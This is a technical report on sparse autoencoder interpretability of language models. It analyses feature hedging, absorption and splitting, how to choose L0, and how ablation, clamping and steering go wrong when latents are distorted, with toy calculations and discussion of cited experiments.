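L0 affected hedging much less than width did. Across L0 values from about 5 to 200, only BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 seemed to hedge more. The layer made no large difference either. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty can remove hedging between positively correlated features.

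These results support the toy account, but hedging degree has some problems as a measure of how mixed the latents are.

Hedging degree is an average over all the old latents, while the number of new ones stays at 64. Suppose each new latent removed stray parts from five old ones, by the same amount each time, for a total of 320. That would change every latent in an SAE with 128, but only 0.5% of those in an SAE with 65,536. Hedging degree would therefore fall with width even if each new latent had the same effect. It also detects only the stray parts that belong to the 64 new features, so a wide SAE could still have parts of thousands of other features mixed into its latents.

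Feature splitting can also raise the score. Suppose a clean latent for words in L has decoder f, and a new latent takes over the capitalised words. The old and new decoders may then become f − 0.3u and f + 0.3u, where u is the direction for capitalisation. The old decoder has changed by −0.3u, which lies partly along the new decoder, even though the old decoder contained no u before the split.

The random baseline is probably too lenient as well. Trained latents tend to lie in directions where the activations vary a lot, and ordinary drift in training should also follow those directions. Some overlap above the random level could therefore occur without hedging, so the small score at 65,536 latents is weak evidence that hedging remains at that size. The absolute score also rises with N until N reaches about 250.

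### The CSS latent and the "rel" latent

Chanin and colleagues also trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, then added one latent and continued training. After that, the new latent fired on references in HTML code to CSS files, which control how a web page looks.

They then searched for the old latent that had lost the most of the new direction and found latent 3094, which fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in links to CSS files. A page can also use "rel" to link other kinds of files, so CSS is roughly a special case of it. The "rel" latent had apparently contained some of the CSS direction while CSS had no latent of its own, and lost it when a CSS latent appeared.

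The latents fit the theory well, and the researchers picked latent 3094 because it changed the most, before reading its examples. But this is only one case, and splitting could also explain it if the new latent took over some of the old one's inputs. The researchers didn't test whether the stray CSS component affected the model's output.

### Too low an L0 also mixes features

An SAE may be unable to use a latent on a given input even when its dictionary contains that latent. If an input has eleven active features and the SAE may use only five latents, six features go without a latent on that input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this shortage has much the same effect as a narrow dictionary.

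Their smallest example had five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input, which they call the true L0. One feature, f0, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from this correct solution, but training moved the SAE away from it. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f0 but no component of one another. With a correlation of −0.4, the f0 component was negative instead, and with no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

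Mixing increased as L0 fell. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features, even though 1.7 is only 15% too low.

A larger example had 50 features, 50 latents and a true L0 of 11:

| L0 in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes correlated features, and those for common features suffer most |
| 11 | The SAE learns the true features |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

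To find out why, the researchers built an SAE with the correct directions and also limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE reached 2.73 with the wrong directions. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and choosing the design with the lowest curve. In this toy model, they would reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11.

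An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 came down from 20 learned the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that mixed latents are a local minimum at a low L0, and that no comparable pressure keeps the SAE in the wrong solution at a high L0. A forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, reports that a toy SAE trained on a low-L0 and a high-L0 loss together recovered the true features when the two losses were balanced correctly. The post credits the high-L0 loss with preventing hedging.

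The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, it was near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the other 25 features, as expected with so narrow a dictionary.

### What the proof leaves out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum when L0 is too low, for an SAE with tied weights, no biases, a TopK rule and one latent per feature. Suppose that on some inputs latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j doesn't make the top k. As in the single-latent case, tilting latent i slightly towards feature j lowers the error on those inputs in proportion to the tilt, while any added error on other inputs grows only with the square of the tilt.

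The proof requires only that the features sometimes occur together. The authors add that correlation sets the sign of the mixing, with anti-correlated features producing a negative tilt, but the proof doesn't support this. Feature strengths are positive, so the helpful tilt is always positive too. The proof also doesn't explain why uncorrelated features didn't mix in the experiment. The decoder bias, which the trained SAEs have and the SAE in the proof lacks, is again the likely reason for both. It can supply the average of what the latents miss, leaving them to correct only departures from that average.

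The bias also limits how large a negative part can be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the latent for French poetry might contain a negative part of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. By the formula for a narrow dictionary, if the features have equal strength, that part can't exceed the frequency of "Harry Potter" in other text. If that frequency is one token in 100,000, the limit is 0.00001. A positive part has no such limit, because a feature that is rare overall can be common where the latent fires. Serious hedging in language models should therefore come mostly from positive associations or from very common features.

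Another example in the paper has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. On 40% of inputs f1 occurs alone, on another 40% it occurs with f2, and f2 never occurs alone. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4. Replacing the first latent with a 60:40 mixture of f1 and f2 lowers this to 0.154, and the paper presents this as evidence that a low L0 rewards mixing. But full absorption, with one latent along f1 and the other along f1 + f2, has zero error because the top-1 rule picks the right latent each time. Too low an L0 can therefore favour absorption over hedging when the features form a hierarchy and both have latents, as in the earlier toy experiment with k = 2.

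In both papers, reconstruction error drives hedging, but the sparsity level also matters. Hedging doesn't require a sparsity penalty, since TopK and BatchTopK SAEs mix features without one. But reconstruction error causes this mixing only when a feature has no latent to represent it, and either a narrow dictionary or a tight limit on L0 can leave a feature without a latent.

The small effect of L0 on hedging degree doesn't contradict this. Adding 64 latents to an SAE whose L0 is too low doesn't raise the limit on how many can fire, so the old latents may stay just as mixed, and hedging degree wouldn't reflect that mixing.

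### Which L0 is right for a language model

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the SAE's decoder. If many latents contain part of the same common feature, their decoder directions overlap more. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In the toy model with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 for both JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs.

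They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell below about 200, the average similarity rose sharply in both models. Sparse probes on over 100 classification tasks also did best at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The agreement between the two measures is encouraging because the similarity doesn't use labels. But the similarity doesn't give a precise target for L0, since on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B it stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. The paper recommends it mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low.

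A single best L0 may not exist. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, so the setting was probably too high for some and too low for others. The best L0 may also depend on the task. The probes reported for layer 12 combined 16 latents each, whereas single Gemma Scope latents for a word's first letter did best at an L0 of 25–100. A researcher who wants to edit a model with one latent at a time might therefore prefer a sparser SAE than the 16-latent probes suggest.

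### How hedging differs from absorption

Chanin and colleagues set out the differences between the two problems, and the table adds the qualifications from the later work.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error, when a feature has no latent available | Pressure to use fewer or weaker latents |
| Latents in the dictionary | One of the features usually has none | Both features have one |
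| Effect of more width | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Effect of too low an L0 | More mixing, even at full width | More absorption |
| Encoder and decoder | Both change in the same way | The parent's encoder and the child's decoder change |
| Relation between features | Any correlation, positive or negative | A hierarchy, or a strong association |

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, because it mixes more features into each latent. Raising L0 from a very low value, by contrast, should reduce both problems until precision starts to fall.

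Hedging adds some of the child feature's direction to the encoder of the parent's latent, so the latent fires more strongly when the child is present, whereas absorption subtracts that direction, so the latent fires weakly or not at all. Chanin and colleagues modified the Matryoshka SAE so that these opposite effects partly cancel.

*HiPACE* departs from the original definition of hedging by describing it as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. It rules out hedging as an explanation of its results because the median cosine between the two was 0.94. Under the original definition, however, hedging changes both directions alike, so one would expect a hedged latent to have a high cosine.

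For the same reason, a researcher can't spot a hedged latent by comparing its encoder with its decoder. A mixed latent may not even be an error in the SAE, since the model itself can merge correlated features, as Shi and colleagues point out. If Gemma represented "rel" and CSS partly along one shared direction, a latent with that direction would describe the model correctly, even if it were hard to label neatly. The toy experiments can't show whether this happens in real models, because the researchers chose the true features in advance.

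The ablation test used on the "short" latent could give some evidence, with a CSS probe in place of the letter probe. If ablating the CSS part of the "rel" latent changes the model's predictions about style files but not its other predictions about "rel", the model can use the CSS and "rel" features separately, and the latent has mixed them.

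## What ablation, clamping and steering do with a distorted latent

Every edit to a single latent changes the model's activation along that latent's decoder direction, but only ablation and clamping use the encoder to set the size of the change. The resulting errors therefore depend on whether training has distorted the encoder, the decoder or both.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write any intervention on an activation x as x + Δ(x). The edit Δ(x) is constant for steering and varies with the input for ablation. The encoder affects the result only through Δ(x), because later layers process the edited activation the same way however the edit was chosen. We can therefore judge an intervention by comparing its result with that of the same intervention in a clean dictionary, which has one correct latent per feature.

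The comparisons below are calculations made for this report, not measurements. They cover only the change to the activation, and doubling a feature there does not necessarily double its effect on the model's output.

### Full absorption

Consider an example with a parent feature f1 ("starts with S"), a child feature f2 ("short") and full absorption (δ = 1). The parent's latent fires on f1 alone but not on f1 + f2. The child's latent fires on f1 + f2 and writes both the f1 and f2 directions.

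| Edit | On f1, clean | On f1, absorbed | On f1 + f2, clean | On f1 + f2, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the parent's latent | 0 | 0 | f2 | f1 + f2 |
| Ablate the child's latent | f1 | f1 | f1 | 0 |
| Clamp the parent's latent at 1 | f1 | f1 | f1 + f2 | 2f1 + f2 |
| Clamp the child's latent at 1 | f1 + f2 | 2f1 + f2 | f1 + f2 | f1 + f2 |
| Steer by the parent's decoder | 2f1 | 2f1 | 2f1 + f2 | 2f1 + f2 |
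| Steer by the child's decoder | f1 + f2 | 2f1 + f2 | f1 + 2f2 | 2f1 + 2f2 |
| Project out the parent's decoder | 0 | 0 | f2 | f2 |
| Project out the child's decoder | f1 | 0.5f1 − 0.5f2 | f1 | 0 |

Ablating the parent's latent does nothing to *short*, because the latent is already at zero, so the activation keeps its one unit of f1. Clamping the latent at 1 should change nothing, since that unit is already there, but the encoder gives a value of 0, so the clamp adds a second unit.

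An average over many words can hide this. If the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, ablation still removes f1 from four-fifths of the inputs that have it. But the effect on the output can fall by more than a fifth, because to first order it is the average of z_1 times the output's sensitivity to f1. If that sensitivity is 1 when the parent is alone and 3 when the child is present, a clean latent gives an average effect of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.35, and the absorbed one gives only 0.20. Guo and colleagues' analysis includes a term for this, the edit–gradient covariance, which is nonzero when the size of an edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together.

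The problem remains when two edits are combined. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B names for a word. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for a new letter to its average value on words with that letter. If g is the direction for the new letter, these edits turn f1 + f2 into f2 + g when the dictionary is clean. With absorption the result is f1 + f2 + g, so the activation contains the directions for both letters.

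The child's latent has the opposite problem, because editing it changes more than its label suggests. Ablating "short" also removes the first letter, and clamping or steering with it also adds the first letter. On an input with neither feature, a clean "short" latent would add f2 without f1, which never occurs in the training data. The absorbed latent adds f1 + f2, which is what the model normally has for *short*. The absorbed latent may therefore work better for making the model behave as if it had read that word, but it gives the wrong answer about what the model does with f2 alone.

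### Partial absorption and varying strengths

With partial absorption the errors are smaller but affect the same edits.

| Edit | Input | Result for any δ | Result for δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the parent's latent | f1 + f2 | δf1 + f2 | 0.5f1 + f2 |
| Ablate the child's latent | f1 + f2 | (1 − δ)f1 | 0.5f1 |
| Clamp the parent's latent at c | f1 + f2 | (c + δ)f1 + f2 | 1.5f1 + f2, for c = 1 |
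| Clamp the child's latent at c | f1 | (1 + cδ)f1 + cf2 | 1.5f1 + f2, for c = 1 |

At δ = 0.5, ablating the parent's latent leaves half of f1 in place. In the toy run with varying strengths, where δ was about 0.78, the same ablation would leave about 78%.

Ablation can also remove too much of the parent feature when the parent's strength varies. If that strength is only 0.5, the child's latent still adds about 0.78f1 to the reconstruction, so ablating the latent leaves 0.5 − 0.78 = −0.28 of f1. Before the edit, the SAE error term cancelled the excess, and this term stays in place when the latent is set to zero.

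Ablation gives a similar result when the child sometimes occurs alone. In the run with 95% co-occurrence, the child's latent fired at 0.95 on an input that contained only f2. Ablating it would leave about 0.10f2 − 0.30f1, so the edit would push the activation in the direction opposite to f1 ("starts with S"), although the input didn't contain that feature.

The distortion is worse when two children are active at once. Suppose f1 is "US city", its children f2 and f3 are "New York" and "Detroit", and both children have fully absorbed the parent. On the input f1 + f2 + f3, both child latents fire, so the SAE reconstructs 2f1 + f2 + f3 and the error term is −f1. Ablating "New York" leaves f3, which is Detroit without "US city". Ablating both children leaves −f1, whereas a clean dictionary would leave f1. Training might find different weights if such inputs were common, but rare combinations have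 little effect on it.

A clamp value also makes sense only relative to the latent's usual values. In the absorption model of Suvorikova and colleagues, decoders have unit length. On the input f1 + f2, where both features have strength 1, the absorbing latent fires at √2, about 1.41, and its decoder contains 0.71 of each direction. Clamping it at 1 would reduce both features to 0.71, so reproducing the clamps in the first table requires setting it to 1.41. Rescaling doesn't affect ablation, because the product z_j d_j stays the same.

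In their model, the absorbing latent and the clean latent for the specific feature have an activation similarity of exactly 1, meaning they fire on the same inputs in the same proportions. A researcher would give them the same label. But the cosine between their decoders is 0.71 when the strengths are equal, and only ablating the absorbing latent removes f1.

### Edits that don't use the encoder

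In this model of absorption, only edits that use the parent's encoder fail. The parent's decoder is still exactly f1, so steering with it adds the right direction, and projecting it out removes f1 from every input, including *short*.

This suggests a way to repair clamping. Instead of relying on z_1, one can project the decoder direction out and then add c times that direction:

x′ = x − (d_1 · x) d_1 + c d_1

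When the activation is f1 + f2 and c = 1, the projection removes one unit of f1 and the last term adds one back, so the activation doesn't change. This matches clamping in a clean dictionary.

Changing the rule for when to clamp doesn't help in the same way. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tested "minimum clamping", which changes a latent only if its value is below the target. An absorbed parent's latent is zero on *short*, so it is below any positive target and the clamp still adds too much. *AxBench* found that minimum clamping made no significant difference to steering performance.

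Conditional steering depends on the encoder's reading as well as the decoder direction. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tried three kinds of steering to reduce toxic output. The first, constant steering, subtracts a fixed multiple of the decoder direction at every token. The second does so only at tokens where the encoder's reading exceeds a threshold of a tenth of the latent's maximum activation. The third steers the whole input if any token in it exceeds the threshold.

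In conditional steering, the encoder determines where to steer but not by how much, so absorption affects it differently from ablation. Suppose the parent's latent has a maximum activation of 1 and activates at 0.22 on f1 + f2, as in the toy run. Ablation would subtract only 0.22f1, but conditional steering with a strength of 1 would subtract all of f1, because 0.22 is above the threshold of 0.1. Under full absorption the latent's activation is zero, so steering by token misses the word. Steering by input may still reach it if another word in the text activates the latent.

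Two things can make even the parent's decoder unreliable in a real SAE.

Overlap between features in the model is one cause of side effects. Suppose an unrelated feature g has a cosine of 0.2 with f1. Projecting f1 out of an activation that contains only g leaves g − 0.2f1, which lowers the dot product with g only from 1 to 0.96. Steering with 10f1 raises the same dot product by 2, twice the normal strength of g. The side effects of overlap therefore grow with the steering strength, even if the decoder is perfect.

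The decoder may also be imperfect. Too low an L0 mixes correlated features into the decoders, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations led to more mixing in toy SAEs. A low L0 also encourages absorption, so the parent decoder is more likely to be mixed in the SAEs where a researcher most needs it to be clean.

### Splitting: one latent or the whole set

Suppose a concept with direction p, such as "starts with L", has split into two latents with decoders p + g1 and p + g2, where g1 stands for lowercase and g2 for uppercase. The three vectors p, g1 and g2 are orthogonal, with lengths 1, 0.3 and 0.3. Lowercase words that have the concept produce the activation p + g1, uppercase ones produce p + g2, and exactly one latent fires on each word. Without splitting, a single latent with decoder p would fire on both kinds of word.

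| Edit | On a lowercase word, p + g1 | On an uppercase word, p + g2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate a clean latent for p | g1 | g2 |
| Ablate the lowercase latent | 0 | p + g2 |
| Ablate both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Steer by a clean decoder p | 2p + g1 | 2p + g2 |
| Steer by the lowercase decoder | 2p + 2g1 | 2p + g1 + g2 |
| Clamp both latents at 1 | 2p + g1 + g2 | 2p + g1 + g2 |

Ablating one latent has no effect on words that belong to the other. Steering with one latent affects all words, but it also adds the specific part g1 to uppercase words.

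*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a model's assistant persona, gives a reason to steer rather than ablate. If several latents carry a behaviour, ablating one can leave the behaviour intact and understate that latent's role. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour it was known to affect. Steering avoids this problem because it adds the latent's direction regardless of which latents are active. However, a successful steering test shows only that adding the direction can produce the behaviour, not how much of the behaviour the latent normally accounts for or whether p or g1 is responsible.

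A theorem from Suvorikova and colleagues limits how similar the effects of ablating two latents can be. They measure the cosine, across inputs, between the changes in output that the two ablations cause. To first order, if the model's sensitivity is the same on every input, this cosine can't exceed the latents' activation similarity. It is therefore zero for two pieces that never fire together, and it remains zero if the sensitivity varies. Yet the two pieces in the example are almost interchangeable for steering, because their decoders have a cosine of 0.92 and steering with either adds nearly the same vector.

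Directional ablation falls between the two. Projecting the lowercase decoder out of an uppercase word leaves about 0.08p − 0.92g1 + g2. This removes 92% of p, even though the lowercase latent doesn't fire on the word, and adds a negative lowercase component.

Editing every latent in the set covers every word, but each latent's direction still mixes p with a specific part. Ablating both latents therefore removes the specific parts along with p. Here those parts make up 8% of each activation's squared length, and the loss would be larger if the latents differed more.

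*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes one way to build such a set. The method takes a latent from one SAE and builds a set of up to eight latents from another, adding one at a time. Each step adds the latent that brings the set's combined contribution closest to what the original latent writes. If the original latent writes p, adding the lowercase latent reduces the squared distance on lowercase words from 1 to 0.09, and adding the uppercase latent does the same for uppercase words. The remaining 0.09 comes from g1 and g2, and no choice between these two latents can remove it.

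Clamping the whole set of latents requires rescaling the values. Clamping both latents at 1 gives every word 2p + g1 + g2, which doubles p and erases the difference between uppercase and lowercase. In general, clamping n latents at c each gives nc units of p. Clamping each at c/n instead gives the intended c units of p, plus c times the average of their specific parts.

The average of the decoders is also better for steering than any single decoder. It keeps all of p, while the specific part shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3/√n, or about 0.11 for eight pieces. The specific parts can cancel completely, as in the earlier example with decoders f + 0.3u and f − 0.3u (before scaling to unit length), where the average is exactly f.

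Goyal and colleagues summed, rather than averaged, the decoders of all the toxicity latents they had found in a layer of the wider SAE, then multiplied the sum by the average steering factor. This nearly closed the gap with the narrower SAE. But a sum of n decoders pushes n times as hard along any direction they share, and these layers had between three and eight relevant latents. Since toxicity fell as steering strength increased, some of the improvement may have come from the stronger push. Using the average at the same strength would separate the two explanations.

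Editing a group of latents together can also help when they aren't pieces of one concept in this strict sense. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), edits to groups of latents for country facts succeeded in 90–96% of cases, compared with 75–83% for edits to the single most influential latent.

### Hedging: the wrong direction in every edit

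A hedged latent mixes features in both its encoder and its decoder. For example, the single latent from the earlier derivation is proportional to f1 + 0.236f2, which is 0.97f1 + 0.23f2 at unit length. Its value is 0.97 on f1 and 1.20 on f1 + f2.

| Edit | On f1, clean | On f1, hedged | On f1 + f2, clean | On f1 + f2, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the latent | 0 | 0.05f1 − 0.22f2 | f2 | −0.17f1 + 0.72f2 |
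| Clamp it at 3 | 3f1 | 2.97f1 + 0.47f2 | 3f1 + f2 | 2.75f1 + 1.41f2 |
| Steer by twice its decoder | 3f1 | 2.95f1 + 0.46f2 | 3f1 + f2 | 2.95f1 + 1.46f2 |
| Project out its decoder | 0 | 0.05f1 − 0.22f2 | f2 | −0.17f1 + 0.72f2 |

On an input that contains only f1, ablation removes 95% of f1 but also subtracts f2, which the activation did not contain. Measuring only the change in f1 would miss this error. If the "rel" latent has a hedged CSS component, for example, ablating it on a link to some other kind of file pushes the activation away from CSS. When both features are present, ablation removes too much f1 and over a quarter of f2.

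Directional ablation gives the same results as ablation for this latent because its encoder and decoder are the same vector. Whenever the latent fires, z_j equals the amount that the projection removes. Directional ablation avoids the encoder, but this doesn't help because the decoder has the same error.

A different strength doesn't help with steering either. Every unit of f1 comes with 0.236 units of f2, so adding 10 units of f1 also adds 2.36 units of f2, more than twice the normal amount.

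When two features are anti-correlated, the latent for one contains a negative component of the other instead of a positive one. In the earlier example, the latent for f1 writes f1 − 0.1f2 to compensate for the decoder bias. Steering with it therefore suppresses f2, and adding 10 units of f1 this way would cancel f2 completely on an input that had it. Ablating the latent on an input of f1 removes f1 but adds 0.1f2. The earlier formula implies that the effect should be negligible for rare features.

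An SAE could get a perfect score for concept recovery and still have these problems. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out that researchers usually steer with the one latent that correlates best with a concept, and that this latent can be a linear mixture of several concepts even when all of them are easy to recover from the full set of latents. Predicting the effect of steering by linear extrapolation also requires each concept to have its own latent. In the SAEs the paper tested, most latents responded to one concept, but many concepts were spread over several latents.

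If a researcher has a probe for f2, projecting the probe's direction out of the latent's decoder vector leaves a multiple of f1. Steering and directional ablation then work as they would in a clean dictionary. Ablating the latent's activation improves less because the encoder still responds to f2. On f1 + f2, the latent is therefore too active, and ablating it leaves −0.17f1 + f2. The probe also has to separate f2 from f1 better than the latent does, and it may not if its training examples contain the same correlation. Those examples should therefore include some in which one feature occurs without the other.

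### Which edit fails with which distortion

In the next table, an edit is "missed" if it changes the target concept only partly or not at all, "excessive" if it changes the target too much, and "collateral" if it changes another concept.

| Latent edited | Ablation | Clamping | Steering | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of a split | Missed on the other pieces' inputs, collateral on its own | Excessive on the other pieces' inputs, collateral on all | Collateral | Mostly correct on the target, collateral |
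| All pieces of a split | Collateral | Excessive unless scaled down, collateral | Excessive unless averaged, collateral | Collateral |
| Parent, after absorption | Missed when the child is present | Excessive when the child is present | Correct | Correct |
| Child, after absorption | Collateral | Collateral | Collateral | Collateral |
| Hedged latent | Collateral, slightly excessive when both features are present | Collateral | Collateral | Collateral, slightly excessive when both features are present |

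Based on these patterns, a researcher can run checks before relying on an edit. The checks require a unit-length probe direction p for the target concept, and labelled inputs with and without a suspected second concept.

The most informative quantity is the share of the target that the latent supplies on each input, z_j(d_j · p)/(x · p). Chanin and colleagues proposed this ratio for finding absorbing latents, but it can also distinguish between distortions. If the probe matches f1 exactly, the toy examples give:

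| Latent | Share on f1 | Share on f1 + f2 | Added by one unit of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | f1 |
| Parent, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | f1 |
| Parent, δ = 1 | 1 | 0 | f1 |
| Hedged, positive | 0.95 | 1.17 | 0.97f1 + 0.23f2 |
| Hedged, negative | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.995f1 − 0.10f2 |

(The last row assumes that the encoder and decoder have the same direction.) Adding the second concept lowers the share under absorption and raises it under positive hedging. Negative hedging also lowers the share, so it could look like mild absorption if the share is the only measurement. Steering distinguishes the two. Adding the parent's decoder direction to inputs with neither concept shouldn't change the reading of a probe for the second concept if the parent is absorbed, but it lowers or raises that reading if the parent is hedged. Overlap between the true features can also change the reading, so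 a small shift is weak evidence of hedging.

A split latent has a share near 1 on some inputs and near 0 on others. The coverage test described earlier distinguishes splitting from absorption, and the shares make that test more precise. When a concept is split, the shares of its pieces add up to about 1 on every input with the concept, whereas with absorption they add up to less on some inputs. If the missing part is in the SAE error term, editing more latents won't change it.

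Comparing ablation with directional ablation, using the same decoder direction for both, is a quicker test that needs no labels for the second concept. If the latent is an absorbed parent or one piece of a split, directional ablation affects the model on many inputs where the target concept is present but ablation does nothing. If the latent is hedged, the two edits have nearly the same effect, so agreement doesn't rule out hedging.

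One can check a suspected child latent by removing the probe direction from its decoder and repeating the ablation, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" latent. Under full absorption, this changes the decoder from f1 + f2 to f2, so ablating the latent when the activation is f1 + f2 leaves f1, as it should. The modified decoder can therefore also be used for the intervention itself. But if the model's own directions for f1 and f2 overlap, the modification also removes a legitimate part of f2.

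Each of these checks also needs a measurement of the model's output, because the size of a change in the activation is a poor predictor of its effect. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by a statistic based on activations and outputs, without intervening. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd changed the activation only a quarter as much, yet raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

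## Measured effects on interventions in language models

Ablating a parent feature's latent can't work on inputs where that latent is inactive, so some of the predicted failures can be established without experiments. Experiments are needed to show how much the predicted failures matter for the edits researchers actually make, and whether absorption, splitting or hedging causes a given edit to fail.

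The most direct evidence that absorption distorts interventions is still the ablation on the word *short*, where removing a latent labelled "short" also removed the model's preference for the letter S. The absorption rates that Chanin and colleagues reported extend this evidence to other words. Their metric counts a token only if ablating one latent is predicted to reduce the model's preference for the correct letter clearly more than ablating any other latent would. Each counted token is therefore also a case where removing that latent is predicted to have an unintended side effect.

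### Swapping a word's first letter

The letter-swapping edit is a more practical test of the same latents. It zeroes the latent for a word's true first letter and sets the latent for another letter, chosen at random, to its average value. Chanin and colleagues measured how much the probability of the correct letter fell and how much the new letter's rose, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in layers 0–9 of Gemma 2 2B.

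With the best SAEs, in layers 7–9, the edit replaced the letter to a substantial degree. Narrower SAEs did better than wider ones, and an L0 between 75 and 150 worked best. The averages hid large differences between words, since the edit changed some words completely and left others unaffected. Success also varied with the old letter and the new one.

Absorption would explain much of this, because it gets worse with width and at a low L0. Chanin and colleagues relate the pattern to the latents' F1 scores, but in these layers the mean F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25–50, below the best range for editing. The two ranges probably differ because every word in the experiment has the letter to be removed. False positives therefore can't spoil the removal, so recall matters more than precision, and recall rises with L0.

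The words that the edit doesn't affect are harder to explain. If another latent has fully absorbed the old letter, the edited activation contains the directions for both letters, so the new letter should gain at least some probability. For the edit to have no effect, the new letter's direction must also be too weak relative to the old letter's. This could happen if the average used to set the new letter's latent includes words where that latent is zero. For example, a latent that is 10 on 70% of its letter's words and zero on the rest would be set to only 7.

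An edit can also leave a word unaffected when no absorption has occurred. In the SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that letter latents missed. Chanin and colleagues didn't check whether the unaffected words were the ones their absorption metric had flagged, so their experiment shows only a correlation between editing success and the settings that reduce absorption.

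If the encoder is at fault, projecting the old letter's decoder direction out of the activation, instead of setting its latent to zero, should make the intervention work on the words it left unaffected. Distinguishing absorption from a threshold that is too high would also require ablating the suspected absorbing latent on the same words.

### Ablating a concept and asking a probe

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) test whether a small set of latents contains all of a concept and nothing else. Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation for both because steering is too easy a test. Steering with a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if many latents carry the concept, but ablation removes the concept only if the researcher has found all of them.

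Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained to recognise a profession on data in which gender identifies the profession. The k latents most associated with gender are then set to zero, and SCR measures how much better the same probe recognises the profession without retraining.

For TPP, Karvonen and colleagues ablate the k latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and rerun the probes for all the classes. The score is high only if the probe for that class gets much worse while the others stay accurate. For both tests, k ranges from 5 to 500, and they focus on 20 because a person could still inspect that many latents.

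The results below are invented to illustrate what TPP could reveal. Both probes start at 95% accuracy (chance is 50%), and the edit ablates 20 latents for "dentist".

| Dictionary | Dentist probe afterwards | Surgeon probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 95% |
| "Dentist" split into 60 pieces | 80% | 95% |
| "Dentist" partly absorbed by other latents | 80% | 95% |
| "Dentist" latents hedged with "surgeon" | 50% | 80% |

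Hedging shows up as damage to the other probe. Splitting and absorption look the same at k = 20, because both leave part of the concept behind, but raising k could separate them. If a concept is split into 60 latents, ablating all 60 would remove it cleanly, while ablating absorbing latents would also remove the specific concepts they represent. The distortions are harder to distinguish with SCR, because missed gender information and accidental damage to profession information both lower the same accuracy figure.

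SCR and TPP don't run the model after the edit, so they don't show whether the model still acts on the concept. This limitation, the noise, and the scores that fell during training in Chanin's audit make both tests poor evidence for blaming a particular distortion.

### AxBench and the choice of latent

*AxBench* measures steering on open-ended text. Its concepts are the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four sites in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the researchers steer the model while it answers ten ordinary instructions. A language model then gives each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

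Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. One method that edits activations, ReFT-r1, came close to both. It learns a single direction from labelled examples and uses it to detect and steer a concept. SAEs did worse than both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, which steers with the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

The comparison with difference-in-means is the most useful, because that method also only adds one fixed vector at the same site. Its better score means that a better direction was available, so the SAE's shortfall can't come only from the limits of adding a vector. Reconstruction error can't explain the shortfall either, since steering never replaces the activation with a reconstruction. Steering strength is not an obvious cause, because each concept was scored on half the instructions using the strength that worked best on the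 other half.

Absorption is also a poor explanation for the steering result, because in the toy model it leaves the parent's decoder intact. Hedging or splitting could do more harm by adding unwanted components, which might lower the ratings for fluency or following instructions. But *AxBench* doesn't test for either.

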